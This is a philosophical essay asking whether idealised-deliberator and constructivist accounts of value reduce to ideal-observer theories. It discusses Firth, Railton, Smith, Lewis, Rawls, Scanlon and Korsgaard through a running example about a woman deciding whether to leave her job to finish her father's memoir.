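# Do idealised-deliberator accounts of value collapse into ideal-observer theories?

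## The question and the theories it compares

Metaethics asks what moral and other normative claims are about and what could make them true. Several metaethical theories hold that what is good, right or reasonable is whatever idealised deliberators would endorse. These deliberators are agents, actual or imagined, who reason about what to do or value under improved conditions such as full information and consistency. Critics reply that this is the same as an older theory, the ideal-observer theory, to which Roderick Firth gave its best-known modern form in 1952. That theory ties the moral status of a thing to the reaction of an imagined being with specified perfections. The critics think it reduces normative facts to facts about how that being would respond. Whether they are right that the theories are the same depends on what each side claims and on what would make two theories the same.

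### Ana's memoir

Ana thinks she has decisive reason to finish her late father's memoir this year. She knows that finishing it this year requires leaving her job, but she sees no reason to leave.

The case is modelled on an example from Sharon Street, a leading constructivist, about a traveller to Rome who sees no reason to buy a plane ticket. Southwood discusses Street's example at length in *Constructivism About Reasons*. The seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) explains that Street thinks nobody could keep such a set of thoughts together in full consciousness, so the case assumes that Ana has not yet considered hers together.

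Suppose also that she should leave. What makes that true? Perhaps finishing the memoir is worth a year's salary, whatever Ana or anyone else thinks. Perhaps she should leave because she badly wants to finish the book and her job is preventing it. Perhaps it depends on what a calmer and better-informed Ana would decide to do, or would want the actual Ana to do. Or perhaps it depends on whether an impartial onlooker who knew all the facts would approve. People who give these different answers can all advise Ana to hand in her notice while disagreeing about why the advice is right.

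The question is about what Southwood and others call normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of doing something. They differ from motivating reasons, which help explain what a person does. Ana may have an excellent normative reason to leave and never be motivated by it.

### Realism and the Euthyphro question

A normative fact is a fact about what is good, right or required, or about what someone has reason to do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, realists about such facts believe that normative statements are literally true or false, that some of them are true, and that at least some of these truths don't depend on any perspective, actual or hypothetical. Non-cognitivists deny that normative statements describe anything. Error theorists agree with realists that they do, but think they are all false. Many constructivists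 accept the first two realist claims and reject only the third.

Independence allows some reasons to depend on what people do and intend. A realist can grant that Ana has a special reason to finish the memoir because she promised her father she would. The realist adds that the general reason to keep promises does not depend on anyone's having promised, wanted or agreed to anything.

The disagreement goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether they are pious because the gods love them. In secular terms, the question is whether we value things because they are valuable, or whether they are valuable because we value them. The Plato scholar Vogt suggests that, in today's terms, the puzzle may seem to be whether value is independent of attitudes or conferred by them.

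In work described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, Crispin Wright points out that Socrates and Euthyphro both accept that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it. They could therefore agree about whether each particular action is pious. They disagree about what Wright calls the order of determination, which is the question of which half of that claim explains the other.

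Constructivists answer the Euthyphro question by saying that valuing comes first, but so do simple subjectivists, who hold that an agent's actual desires settle what that agent should do. Quasi-realists such as Simon Blackburn give the realist's answer but reject the realist's view of what a moral judgement is. A theory's answer therefore places it in a large family but does not identify it.

### Constructivism and the original position

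Constructivism is the view that the practical standpoint or reasoning of agents, rather than facts independent of it, fixes normative truths. The practical standpoint is the point of view of a creature that values things or takes some things to be reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011, revised 2025) defines constructivism as the view that, if there are normative truths, they do not rest on normative facts that hold regardless of what rational agents would agree on when choosing in specified circumstances.

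The model is John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls imagines free and equal citizens who have to agree on principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are or what they most deeply care about. In Rawls (1999), *A Theory of Justice*, the veil also hides each party's attitude to risk, so that the choice of principles cannot depend on it. Each party still has definite ends, knows that people's ends conflict, and looks for principles that will protect its ends whatever they turn out to be. Rawls calls this imagined situation the original position, and holds that an institution is just if it conforms to the principles the parties would agree to there.

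A realist could accept all of that and treat the original position as a good way of finding out what justice requires. Rawls went further in the 1980 lectures that brought the word "constructivism" into moral theory. He wrote that the parties do not have an undistorted view of a moral order that existed before them, and that there are "no such facts apart from the procedure of construction as a whole".

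He had a small-scale precedent for this, which he called pure procedural justice. If people make a series of fair bets, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is, because there is no separate standard to check it against. A criminal trial does have a separate standard, namely whether the defendant did it, so even an impeccable trial can convict the wrong person. David Enoch, a critic of constructivism whom Southwood quotes, describes the view as an attempt to generalise from the betting case to a whole class of normative facts.

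Constructivist theories differ in how many normative truths they cover. Rawls confined his to justice. T. M. Scanlon offers a similar account of moral wrongness, on which an act is wrong if it conflicts with any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Both are forms of restricted constructivism, which covers one class of normative truths, while the thoroughgoing constructivism that Street and Christine Korsgaard defend covers all normative truths.

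The difference matters a good deal to the question of collapse, because a restricted theory can rely on reasons that it does not explain. Scanlon's account requires reasons for rejecting principles, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a realist can explain those reasons in realist terms. Scanlon himself seems to favour doing so. A thoroughgoing constructivist holds that every reason is a construction, so the theory cannot take any reason as given and has to rely on formal conditions such as consistency and coherence among the things an agent already values. In Ana's case, a restricted constructivist about promises could explain what she owes her father without explaining why memoirs are worth writing. A thoroughgoing constructivist has to explain both, as well as her reason to leave her job.

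Street presents the thoroughgoing view as the limiting case of the restricted one. *Applications in Metaethics* disputes this, with good reason. A restricted theory tests a judgement against further judgements that are correct, whereas the thoroughgoing theory tests it against the agent's other judgements, correct or not. The two theories therefore differ in kind as well as scope.

### The response-dependence schema

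A theory is response-dependent if it holds that a thing has some property because certain subjects would respond to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Philosophers write the general pattern as a schema with blanks:

> x is C if and only if, and because, subjects S would give response R to x under conditions K.

Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989. The stock example is colour, where a thing is red if and because it would look red to normal observers in normal light. Rawls's theory can take the same form. Let C be justice, S free and equal citizens, R agreement to the principles that an institution follows, and K the original position. In an ideal-observer theory, S is the imagined being and R is its approval. Fitting this form is easy and does not count in a theory's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* gives the patently absurd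 example of a theory on which the wrong actions are exactly those that would make J. Edgar Hoover snicker first thing in the morning.

Some ways of filling the blanks are illegitimate. For example, a shape is circular if and only if perfect detectors of circles would judge it circular in perfect circle-detecting conditions. This is true, but it doesn't show that circularity depends on anyone's judgement, because the description of the judges already presupposes facts about which shapes are circles. Conditions K must therefore be described in some way other than "whatever it takes to get the answer right". Likewise, if an ideal deliberator is by definition someone who endorses all and only valuable things, a realist can accept the schema's "if and only if" without giving up realism.

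The word "because" also matters, as Pettit (2005) emphasises in *Response-Dependence Theories*. Without it, the schema would only state that a property and a response go together, which Socrates and Euthyphro both accepted. Pettit describes two ways of understanding even the colour example. Redness might be the disposition to look red, or it might be a physical feature of surfaces that people came to call "red" because it produces the red look. On the physical reading, being red and looking red are still linked, and anyone who understands the word can know that they are, although the property itself is independent of responses.

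Improving the conditions can also change the thing being judged. Wright's example is a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in the dark. Judging colour well requires good light, but when the light goes on, the chameleon turns green. Although it was red in the dark, nobody would have judged it red under good conditions. Idealising Ana raises a similar problem. If she had full information, including every sentence of the finished memoir, she might no longer need a year off to write it, so what she would choose for herself in that state is a poor guide to what the actual Ana should do.

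A response-dependence theory can be reductive or non-reductive. If its descriptions of S, R and K contain no normative terms, the theory explains normative facts in non-normative terms. If they include words such as "reasonable" or "virtuous", it shows how normative notions are connected but does not reduce all of them.

### Three uses of idealised endorsement

Appeals to what idealised deliberators would endorse serve different purposes. A constructivist may mean that their endorsement makes a thing valuable. Street makes a constitutive claim of this kind about judgements that survive reflective scrutiny. *Expressivism and Constructivism* (Lenman 2012) quotes her as saying that their survival is "not only an indication" that they are correct but what their correctness consists in.

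A realist can appeal to the same deliberators as evidence of what is valuable. Someone who is well informed, consistent and unhurried is more likely than most to notice what matters, so Ana would do well to ask what she would think after a month of careful reflection. For the realist, though, what is valuable does not depend on what she would conclude.

Idealised endorsement also has a practical use as a rule for choosing target values, the values that a theory or design sets out to identify and then follow. Suppose Ana appoints a trustee to look after her savings and instructs him to spend them on whatever she would endorse after full reflection. He needs some way of working out what she would endorse, but he can follow the instruction without deciding whether her endorsement creates value, detects it or does neither.

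The uses differ over whether the improved Ana can be mistaken. Suppose that, with all her information and consistency, she decides to stay in her job, and that she is wrong. On the evidential use, this is an ordinary disappointment, since good detectors sometimes fail. The trustee can also admit that she might be wrong and still think the rule better than any other he could follow. On the constitutive use, the supposition makes no sense if Ana really met the conditions, because there is nothing for her decision to be wrong about. Only the constitutive use, then, involves a claim about what normative facts are. The others are compatible with realism and with most of its rivals.

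"Makes" can refer to either of two kinds of explanation that Southwood distinguishes. A normative explanation accounts for particular reasons by citing a more general truth about reasons of the same kind, while a constitutive explanation gives an account of what being such a reason consists in. "Ana should finish the book because she promised" is a normative explanation, and a realist can give it. Idealised endorsement, used constitutively, explains what it is for Ana to have a reason at all.

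Readers have found all of these in Rawls. His 1980 lectures sound constitutive. Southwood takes Rawls to be giving a normative explanation that rests on a general truth about the impartiality of a just society. According to Southwood, Ronald Dworkin argued that the original position only makes vivid some truths about justice that hold without it, which is close to the evidential use. Rawls's later work presents the theory as a practical doctrine that citizens with different philosophies can share. There are signs of this as early as 1980, when he wrote that "the practical social task is primary".

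### What "collapse" can mean

Schwartz and Velasco (2019) warn that constructivism "might well collapse into some other well-known view" once its defenders have to answer traditional metaethical questions. One theory collapses into another if the two are the same. But they might be the same in several respects, and an argument for collapse in one respect may not establish it in the others.

Idealised deliberators might endorse exactly what an ideal observer would approve of, in Ana's case and in every other. The two theories would then give the same verdicts, so any counterexample to one theory's verdicts would also count against the other, and somebody who only wants to know what to do would not need to choose between them. But this would not show that the theories agree about what normative facts are. *Applications in the Philosophy of Religion* (2013), another seminar handout, sets out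 a reading of the *Euthyphro* on which Euthyphro identifies the pious with what every god loves. If he is right, the two must always go together. But properties that always go together need not be identical. Having three sides and having three angles, for example, are arguably different properties, though every triangle has both.

Or the theories might share one form, with both being instances of the response-dependence schema. Any objection that depends only on that form would then apply to constructivism, however its defenders specified the details. Constructivism would also be harder to call novel if it only supplied new details for a familiar schema, although it could still be true. Michael Ridge complains, in a remark that Schwartz and Velasco quote, that constructivists have failed to offer an approach to metaethics that is "at once thoroughgoing, novel, and plausible".

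The most serious charge is that the two theories make the same reduction. Theories can share a form without doing so, which Lenman illustrates with a parallel from utilitarianism. Two philosophers may both accept that a set of norms captures morality if and only if it leads people to promote everyone's welfare as far as possible. One thinks that rightness is a further, non-natural property that all such actions happen to have. The other thinks that promoting welfare is all that rightness is. They agree about which actions are right but disagree about what kind of property rightness is. A constructivist and an ideal-observer theorist could differ in the same way, particularly if the constructivist calls the deliberators "reasonable" in a normative sense, while the ideal-observer theorist describes the observer in purely psychological terms. If both theories do make the same reduction, then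 on either one the fact that Ana should leave her job is a fact about how some improved mind would respond to her leaving it, and constructivism offers no alternative to that kind of naturalism.

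## What ideal-observer and ideal-adviser theories say

An ideal-observer theory appeals to the reactions of an imagined being. An ideal-adviser theory instead starts from a particular person and imagines an improved version of her. What this improved version would want for the actual person determines what is good for her or what she has reason to do. Thoroughgoing constructivists also start from particular agents and what they value, so the charge that constructivism collapses into one of these theories may look different depending on which theory is meant.

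### From the impartial spectator to Firth

David Hume noticed that we sympathise more with pain nearby than with the same pain far away, so people who judged one another's characters only from their own position would constantly contradict each other. Hume thought we avoid this by judging from a "general point of view", which corrects for distance and personal connection. Adam Smith gave a similar role to an imagined person, the impartial spectator. On his account, we approve of someone's feelings when we imagine being in that person's situation and find that we would feel the same. But real onlookers are often misinformed or have a stake in the matter, and we want to deserve praise as well as get it. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, describes how this leads people to imagine a fair and well-informed bystander and judge themselves by that bystander's reactions.

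Kawall (2006) acknowledges in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that it is controversial whether either Hume or Adam Smith was an ideal-observer theorist. Ordinary people can take up Hume's general point of view without knowing everything. Smith's spectator, whom they imagine by drawing on their dealings with one another, doesn't have to know everything either.

Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) proposes an account of what ethical statements mean. To say that x has some ethical property, such as being right, is to say that "any ideal observer would react to x in such and such a way" under specified conditions. This doesn't require believing that such an observer exists, because the statement is about how one would react, just as calling a glass fragile is about what would happen if it fell.

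Firth called his analysis absolutist, meaning that it contains no words like "I" or "my", whose reference shifts with the speaker (Campbell 2018, *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*). If one person says that Ana would be right to leave her job and another denies it, they are making incompatible claims about the same observers. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory because it can explain such disagreement, which theories that tie ethics to someone's state of mind often have trouble doing.

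### The observer's traits

Firth chose the traits by asking what makes us think one person a better moral judge than another. People sometimes decline to judge a case, for example, because they can't properly imagine what it was like for those involved. His observer has six traits:

- It is omniscient about non-ethical facts. In Ana's case it knows how good the memoir would be, how her employer would manage without her and how she would feel about her choice in ten years.
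- It is omnipercipient, which means that it can imagine all of these facts vividly. Someone can know that a stranger is grieving without picturing the grief as clearly as a brother's.
- It is disinterested. It may want people in general to do well, but it doesn't favour anyone in particular.
- It is dispassionate, so it has no jealousy, personal affection or other emotion directed at particular individuals that could sway it.
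- It is consistent, and reacts in the same way to the same act whenever it considers it.
- In other respects it is a normal human being. A being that knew everything but had no human feelings might not react to anything.

None of these descriptions uses a moral term, because the analysis is supposed to explain what moral terms mean. If the observer also knew all the ethical facts, we would have to know what an ethical fact was before we could say what the observer was like. The definition would then be circular, like defining a circle as whatever perfect circle-detectors detect. The observer's reaction must also be described without moral terms, so it can be a feeling of approval but not the belief that the act is right.

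This also explains why Firth requires the observer to be omniscient. Requiring knowledge of only the relevant facts would be more modest, but "relevant" seems to mean morally relevant, which would make the definition circular. Richard Brandt, Firth's main critic and in many ways his ally, thought he could define "relevantly informed" without this circularity, so that omniscience would be unnecessary.

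Firth left out love and compassion for a different reason. Both are psychological states that one can describe without moral language, and he accepted that including them would be no logical mistake, but he doubted that they make anyone a better judge. In a passage Campbell quotes, Firth suggests that their value to a judge comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to accompany them. Campbell disagrees and makes benevolence central to his own observer. Kawall suggests an omniscient observer who is also virtuous, and admits that this requires an independent account of the virtues. Firth's theory is meant to reduce moral facts to non-moral ones, and Kawall's version would not do so without a non-moral account of the virtues.

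### Brandt's standard of correctness and the problem of disagreement

Brandt liked that Firth's theory explains why we value advice from knowledgeable and impartial people, and why we give up opinions that we come to see as products of self-interest. He also liked that it allows moral opinions to be mistaken while still giving feelings a place in moral thought. But as Ben-Moshe points out, Firth used the observer to analyse what moral words mean, whereas Brandt, in what he called the "Qualified Attitude Method", used it mainly as a standard for whether moral judgements are correct.

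A theory of meaning and a standard of correctness face different objections. Many people who call an act wrong have never thought about omniscient observers, and would be surprised to hear that they had been talking about them. That is awkward for a theory of meaning, but a standard of correctness can apply to people's judgements even if they have never heard of it. A defender of the standard still has to explain why the observer's reactions, rather than someone else's, should determine which judgements are correct.

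Brandt also objected that two observers might meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently. The conditions allow this because two normal human beings can differ in temperament and upbringing, and giving both of them every non-ethical fact need not remove the effects of those differences. One ideal observer might respond warmly to Ana's devotion to her father while another is indifferent to it.

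Firth handles such a case by appealing to the reactions of "any" ideal observer. Leaving is right only if all ideal observers would approve of it, and wrong only if all would disapprove. If some would approve and others wouldn't, it is neither. The disagreement therefore doesn't make leaving right for one speaker and wrong for another, and the theory remains absolutist. But the more ideal observers differ, the fewer acts are right or wrong. Brandt was willing to accept a relativist version of the theory instead. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites, describes an intermediate possibility in which ideal observers agree about some moral issues and not others.

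Firth's answer is consistent, but it gives no reason to think that ideal observers would agree. Whether they would depends on human psychology, and the definition can't settle it.

### Railton's ideal adviser

Brandt later applied a similar idea to a person's own desires, arguing that the good is what it would be rational to desire after thorough "cognitive psychotherapy". Railton (1986) acknowledges a debt to this work in *Moral Realism*, though he suspects that Brandt would reject much of what Railton does with it.

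Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without realising it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines an improved version of him, Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons faultlessly about means and ends. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's position. On Railton's account, something is good for a person if it satisfies an interest that the person's improved version would identify in this way.

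It matters that Lonnie-Plus is asked what he wants for Lonnie rather than for himself. He has no use for more information, for instance, because he already has all of it, but he might well want Lonnie to have more. Asking him about Lonnie avoids an obvious version of what philosophers call the conditional fallacy, the problem that the chameleon illustrated.

Railton's theory differs from Firth's in more than its choice of observer. Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of a set of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, which he calls the "reduction basis", and not because Lonnie-Plus wishes for them. Lonnie-Plus would merely take these facts into account. Railton compares him to someone who knows all the physics of a sample of uranium and believes that there is a one in five chance of a certain rate of decay. The person believes this because of the objective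 probability, which the belief does nothing to create.

Railton answers the Euthyphro question roughly as a realist would, holding that Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to want clear liquids because they are good for him. Railton even suggests that we might not need to mention the imaginary adviser if we had a general theory of how people's desires vary with their beliefs. Still, there are countless facts about Lonnie, and it is hard to see what makes some of them his interests except how he would respond to them if he were informed. The theory therefore resembles the view that redness is a physical feature of surfaces which we pick out by how it looks to us. A critic who classes Railton with Firth needs to say whether picking something out by a response is enough to make it response-dependent.

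Railton defines moral rightness differently, from a "social point of view", as what it would be rational to approve of if everyone's interests counted equally and information were full and vivid. This is much closer to Firth's observer. What is rational from this point of view may not be rational for each individual, and Railton accepts that a rational person may have no reason to do what morality requires.

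### Michael Smith and Lewis

Michael Smith's version began as a solution to a puzzle about motivation. In his paper in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Smith sets out three claims that are plausible but seem inconsistent. The first is that moral judgements express beliefs, the second is that someone who makes a moral judgement necessarily has some motivation to act on it, and the third is that motivation requires desire, which is distinct from belief. If all three are true, a belief and a desire are necessarily connected even though they are distinct.

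Smith's solution is that the belief is about desire. He proposes that an act is right for an agent if and only if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason. If Ana believes that, after deliberating properly, she would want to leave her job, but she has no desire to leave, she is irrational by her own standards. Someone who is depressed, for example, can have the belief without the desire, but a rational person who has the belief also has the desire.

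One of Smith's examples of these principles of reason is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, at least other things being equal. This principle uses an evaluative word and is hardly neutral about what matters. Smith's conditions are therefore more demanding than full information, and they don't obviously comply with Firth's ban on moral terms. Smith admits that there may be no valid principles of this kind, in which case every judgement that an act is right would, strictly speaking, be false.

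The 1989 formula is about what the agent would want to do after ideal deliberation, which makes the ideal agent an example to follow. Smith later turned the ideal agent into an adviser. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, describes the later analysis as defining rightness by what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, notes that Smith's account of deliberation includes making one's desires systematically justifiable, so a well-informed adviser can still fall short of the ideal. Smith expects fully rational agents to end up with the same desires. If he is right, much of the difference between each agent having their own adviser and everyone sharing one observer disappears.

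Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, goes further and tries to derive some of the adviser's desires from what it is to be an agent. An ideal agent, he says, has the greatest possible capacity to know the world and to realise its desires, and exercises that capacity robustly, without relying on luck. An agent that reasons well today only because it happened not to want to deceive itself yesterday is relying on luck. So an ideal agent must have a standing desire not to interfere with its own future agency, and another to help develop and maintain it. Since other people can also deceive and obstruct us, Smith extends both desires to everyone's agency. What Ana has reason to do then depends on what an ideal version of her, who also has these desires, would plan for someone in her actual circumstances.

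David Lewis's theory is the least like advice. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), a reprint of his contribution to the symposium, Lewis holds that something of a suitable kind is a value just in case we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, and the ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He says that this reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. He denies that different things would have been valuable if we had been disposed differently, but admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying it. He also rejects Smith's appeal to reason. He thinks that calling a disposition to value the right things "rational" is just playing with words.

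### Comparison with Firth

The theories differ in whose psychology they idealise, what they add to it and which of the resulting responses they count.

| Theory | Whose psychology | What idealisation adds | Which response counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth, on rightness | An imagined observer's | Omniscience about non-ethical facts, vivid imagination, impartiality, calm, consistency | A reaction to the act, such as approval |
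| Railton, on a person's good | That person's own | Complete and vivid knowledge, faultless means-end reasoning | What the improved person would want the actual one to want |
| Smith, on reasons | The agent's own | Ideal agency, including a concern for everyone's agency | What the ideal agent would plan for the actual one |
| Lewis, on value | Ours | The fullest imaginative acquaintance | Desiring to desire the thing |

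All of these theories add information or something close to it, but only Firth includes impartiality among the traits from the start. Railton introduces it separately when he turns to morality, and Smith tries to derive some of it from rationality. Each theory must also explain why responses need improving before they count.

An adviser theory isn't automatically relativist in Firth's sense. What is good for Ana depends on Ana, but everyone who talks about her good means the same improved Ana. But Lewis's "we" is the kind of word Firth wanted to keep out, unless it refers to the same people whoever is speaking.

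### Ana's case

Suppose Ana is the only nurse at a village clinic, which would need a year to replace her. Her patients would suffer while she was away, and the memoir would matter a great deal to her but hardly at all to anyone else.

Firth's observer knows how much the memoir means to Ana and can imagine it as vividly as she can. But it can imagine just as vividly what her absence would mean to each patient, and it has no special attachment to Ana, so it might well disapprove of her leaving. Ana-Plus knows everything the observer knows about the patients. But Ana cares much more about her father than about them, and Railton's idealisation doesn't have to change that, so Ana-Plus might want her to leave.

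These verdicts conflict only if each theory is supposed to tell us the same thing, such as what Ana has most reason to do. Otherwise, leaving might be good for Ana and still be wrong, and it could also be wrong from Railton's social point of view. On Smith's theory the conflict may disappear, because a fully rational Ana would also care about relieving her patients' pain or protecting their agency. Whether it does would depend on how she weighed those concerns against the book.

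The observer takes into account what makes Ana different from other people. If her sister had made their father the same promise but took no pleasure in writing, an ideal observer might approve of Ana's leaving but not of her sister's, because it knows how each of them feels. So a theory can give different verdicts for different people without being an adviser theory. The adviser differs from the observer because it also takes Ana's concerns as its own starting point.

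### Could anyone know the observer's reactions?

Many critics object that a standard like Firth's would be useless. Linda Zagzebski, whom Kawall quotes, says that we can sometimes manage to be impartial, but that it is much harder to imagine being omniscient, let alone how we would then react. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord presents a similar worry as one of Hume's reasons for preferring the general point of view. We don't know all the subtle and long-term effects of a person's character, so we would each guess differently about the observer's reaction and have no common standard.

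Kawall replies that we don't have to occupy the observer's position to predict its reactions. Zoologists can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. The theory also doesn't require us to think about observers when we decide what to do. It is an account of what rightness is, so a father who runs into a burning house to save his child can do the right thing without thinking about observers. If talking to other people is the best way to uncover our biases, as some of the theory's feminist critics argue, an ideal-observer theorist should recommend it too.

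Some obscure fact might still change the observer's mind. For example, its view of a white lie might depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall answers that we have no reason to believe this, and that knowledge doesn't require ruling out every possible error. He appeals to people of outstanding character such as Dorothy Day, who founded houses of hospitality for the homeless in the Depression. Day was well informed about poverty, and there is no sign that she considered remote astronomical facts, so we can expect that a virtuous observer wouldn't either. More ordinary hidden facts, such as an agent's secret motives, will sometimes prevent us from knowing what the observer would think. In those cases Kawall distinguishes the right act from the act that someone with limited knowledge is justified in doing, and he bases blame on the latter.

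Much of this is convincing. Utilitarians can't foresee all the consequences of an act either, and few people think this alone refutes utilitarianism. But the appeal to Day works better for Kawall's virtuous observer than for Firth's, which by definition has no virtues. Unless Day's reactions would stay much the same if she knew more and were less partial, they aren't evidence of what Firth's observer would feel. Ben-Moshe is also sceptical of some of Kawall's solutions, and doubts that they show why the reactions of such a distant being should motivate us.

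The same objection applies to advisers. *Good advice and rational action* raises it against Smith, arguing that agents cannot find out what their fully rational selves would advise and can take advice only from other people. Kawall's reply also helps here, since other people can be good at predicting what a better-informed version of someone would want. A doctor who knew nothing about Lonnie-Plus could still tell Lonnie to drink water. But Ana would have more trouble finding someone who could tell her how much her father's memoir would matter to her if she knew everything.

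## The argument that constructivism is an ideal-observer theory

Firth's observer reacts to acts, whereas the parties in Rawls's original position agree on principles. Critics of constructivism think this difference is superficial, because both theories explain normative facts by how certain imagined people would respond. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Constructivists hold that a normative claim is true because a certain hypothetical procedure would come out in its favour.
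2. A hypothetical procedure comes out in a claim's favour just in case certain subjects would respond in a certain way under certain conditions.
3. A theory is response-dependent if it holds that things have a property because certain subjects would respond to them in a certain way under certain conditions.
4. Ideal-observer theories are response-dependent.
5. So constructivism and ideal-observer theories belong to the same family.

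The first premise follows a definition that Darwall, Gibbard and Railton (1992) give in *Toward fin de siecle ethics*. They say that, for a constructivist, there are no truths of the relevant kind apart from the finding that some hypothetical procedure would have a certain result. Enoch defines constructivism similarly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard and the early Street also understood it this way, though Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argues that procedures are not essential to it.

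The second premise depends on the word "hypothetical". An actual procedure, such as an election, consists of things people did, and its result may depend on who turned up. But nobody has ever been in the original position, so the claim that it favours a principle can only be a claim about how people in that position would respond.

If the premises are true, constructivism and ideal-observer theories share a form. This conclusion is modest, since even absurd theories can have that form, and it leaves open which theory is a version of the other. Southwood notes that someone who defines constructivism in terms of procedures could simply accept that ideal-observer theories are constructivist. He thinks this would be a significant concession, and would prefer a definition that distinguishes the two.

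### Rawls, Scanlon and Korsgaard in the schema

Critics can fill in the schema for the three best-known constructivists as follows.

| Theory | Property | Subjects | Response | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Justice of an institution | Free and equal citizens | Agreeing to principles that the institution conforms to | The original position |
| Scanlon | Wrongness of an act | People seeking principles that everyone can accept | Reasonably rejecting any principles that permit the act | Everyone is informed and nobody is under pressure |
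| Korsgaard | Correctness of a set of moral norms | A rational agent | Willing the norms as a universal law | Reflection on whether to endorse them |

Only Rawls's theory fits the schema easily. The schema is about how people would respond, but Scanlon's formula is about what someone *could reasonably* reject. Informed people might reject a good principle out of spite, and that wouldn't count against the principle. Korsgaard's theory, as Lenman presents it, is about whether it is *possible* for a rational agent to will the norms. We can turn both formulas into claims about what people would do by stipulating that the people are reasonable or rational, but this only moves the normative word from the response to the description of the people.

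Korsgaard might also reject the first premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says in later work that ethical concepts refer to practical problems agents have to solve, not to facts they discover and then apply. If so, she may not be offering a theory of what makes normative claims true in the sense the critics have in mind. That would protect her from the argument but would also make her view look more like non-cognitivism.

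The third premise needs the word "because". Russ Shafer-Landau, a realist, counts a theory as constructivist if it makes a necessary connection between morality and how agents would respond under some conditions. *Rationalist realism and constructivist accounts of morality*, a review essay on his *Moral Realism*, objects that this definition covers some fully realist theories. Rationalists such as Shafer-Landau think that moral requirements necessarily give people reasons, and that reasons must be able to guide a rational agent's choices, so they are committed to such a necessary connection. They don't belong to the family, though, because they can deny that acts are right *because* rational agents would choose them.

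### Two ways of describing the deliberators

Critics then argue that constructivists face a problem whether or not their description of the deliberators contains normative terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this dilemma to Blackburn and to Darwall and colleagues, and treats it as a problem for response-dependence theories in general.

Suppose first that the theory describes its deliberators without normative terms. They have full information, consistent aims and plenty of time, but they need not be reasonable or fair. Constructivism is then a naturalistic reduction, like Firth's theory, and the two have much more in common than their form.

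Deliberators of this kind are not guaranteed to give the right answers. Southwood considers a theory on which morality requires us to follow whatever principles most of us would find it useful to agree to, given what we want. It resembles David Gauthier's contract theory but is cruder, and Southwood doubts Gauthier would accept it. What most people would find useful depends on their desires, and if those are nasty enough, following the principles would be wrong. Giving everyone more information need not help, because a well-informed majority can still want to exploit a minority. The theory may therefore lack extensional adequacy, meaning that it may fail to give the right verdicts.

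It may also fail to capture what normative judgements are about (intensional adequacy). When Ana wonders whether to leave her job, she thinks about her father, the book and her savings. She doesn't seem to be predicting what imaginary people would decide. Street complains that reductive theories of this sort make ethical facts "hostage to the outcome of irrelevant causal processes". If the deliberators' decision depended on some quirk of human psychology, whether Ana should leave would depend on it too.

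What Ana has in mind matters less here than it did for Firth's theory of meaning, because Southwood takes constructivists to be making claims about what explains truths about reasons, not about what the word "reason" means. Street's worry about irrelevant causes still applies, since it concerns what the facts depend on.

Suppose instead that the constructivist calls the deliberators reasonable, in a normative sense. We can then be more confident that they won't endorse exploiting a minority, but the constructivist hasn't explained what being reasonable is. Realists can say that reasonable people are those who respond to independent facts about reasons. Expressivists can say that calling people reasonable expresses an attitude towards them. Error theorists can say that nobody is reasonable, because there is no such property. All of them can accept the constructivist's formula, so it doesn't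 seem to compete with any of their theories.

Korsgaard argues that rationality requires each of us to value our own humanity. Nadeem Hussain and Nishi Shah, in a paper that Lenman discusses, object that she doesn't explain what this valuing is. It might be a belief about humanity, in which case we need to know its content, or it might be an attitude more like love. Lenman thinks the objection is fair. He also thinks that constructivists typically describe their procedures in normative terms, so they aren't reductionists. He uses expressivism to explain the terms they leave unexplained. His constructivism therefore differs from Firth's theory, but it isn't an independent metaethical theory either.

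A restricted constructivist such as Scanlon doesn't have to explain the nature of reasons. But the dilemma returns for theories of morality if we ask, as Shafer-Landau does, whether the description of the deliberators contains *moral* terms. If the deliberators have to respect moral constraints, those constraints hold before any construction, and the realist is right about at least some moral facts. If they don't have to, we have no reason to expect what they agree on to be recognisable as morality, and groups with different starting points may construct different moralities. Zhou (2015), in *Can Rawls' Constructivism Avoid the Euthyphro Dilemma?*, finds a "realism challenge" and a "relativism challenge" in Shafer-Landau's criticism and argues that neither succeeds against Rawls.

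Southwood's reading of Rawls helps with the first challenge. The political philosopher Robert Goodin accuses Rawls of smuggling moral assumptions into an argument for morality. But if Rawls is explaining particular truths about justice by a more general truth about justice, he has to rely on a moral assumption and can do so openly. On this reading, however, his theory no longer tells us what justice consists in.

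Southwood thinks that theories that do try to explain what morality consists in usually run into the dilemma. Followers of Hobbes, who appeal only to the efficient pursuit of one's own ends, can't account for morality's impartiality and concern for others. The most popular Kantian theories use a richer notion of reasonableness, but they have to rely on moral views to determine which reasons count and how much.

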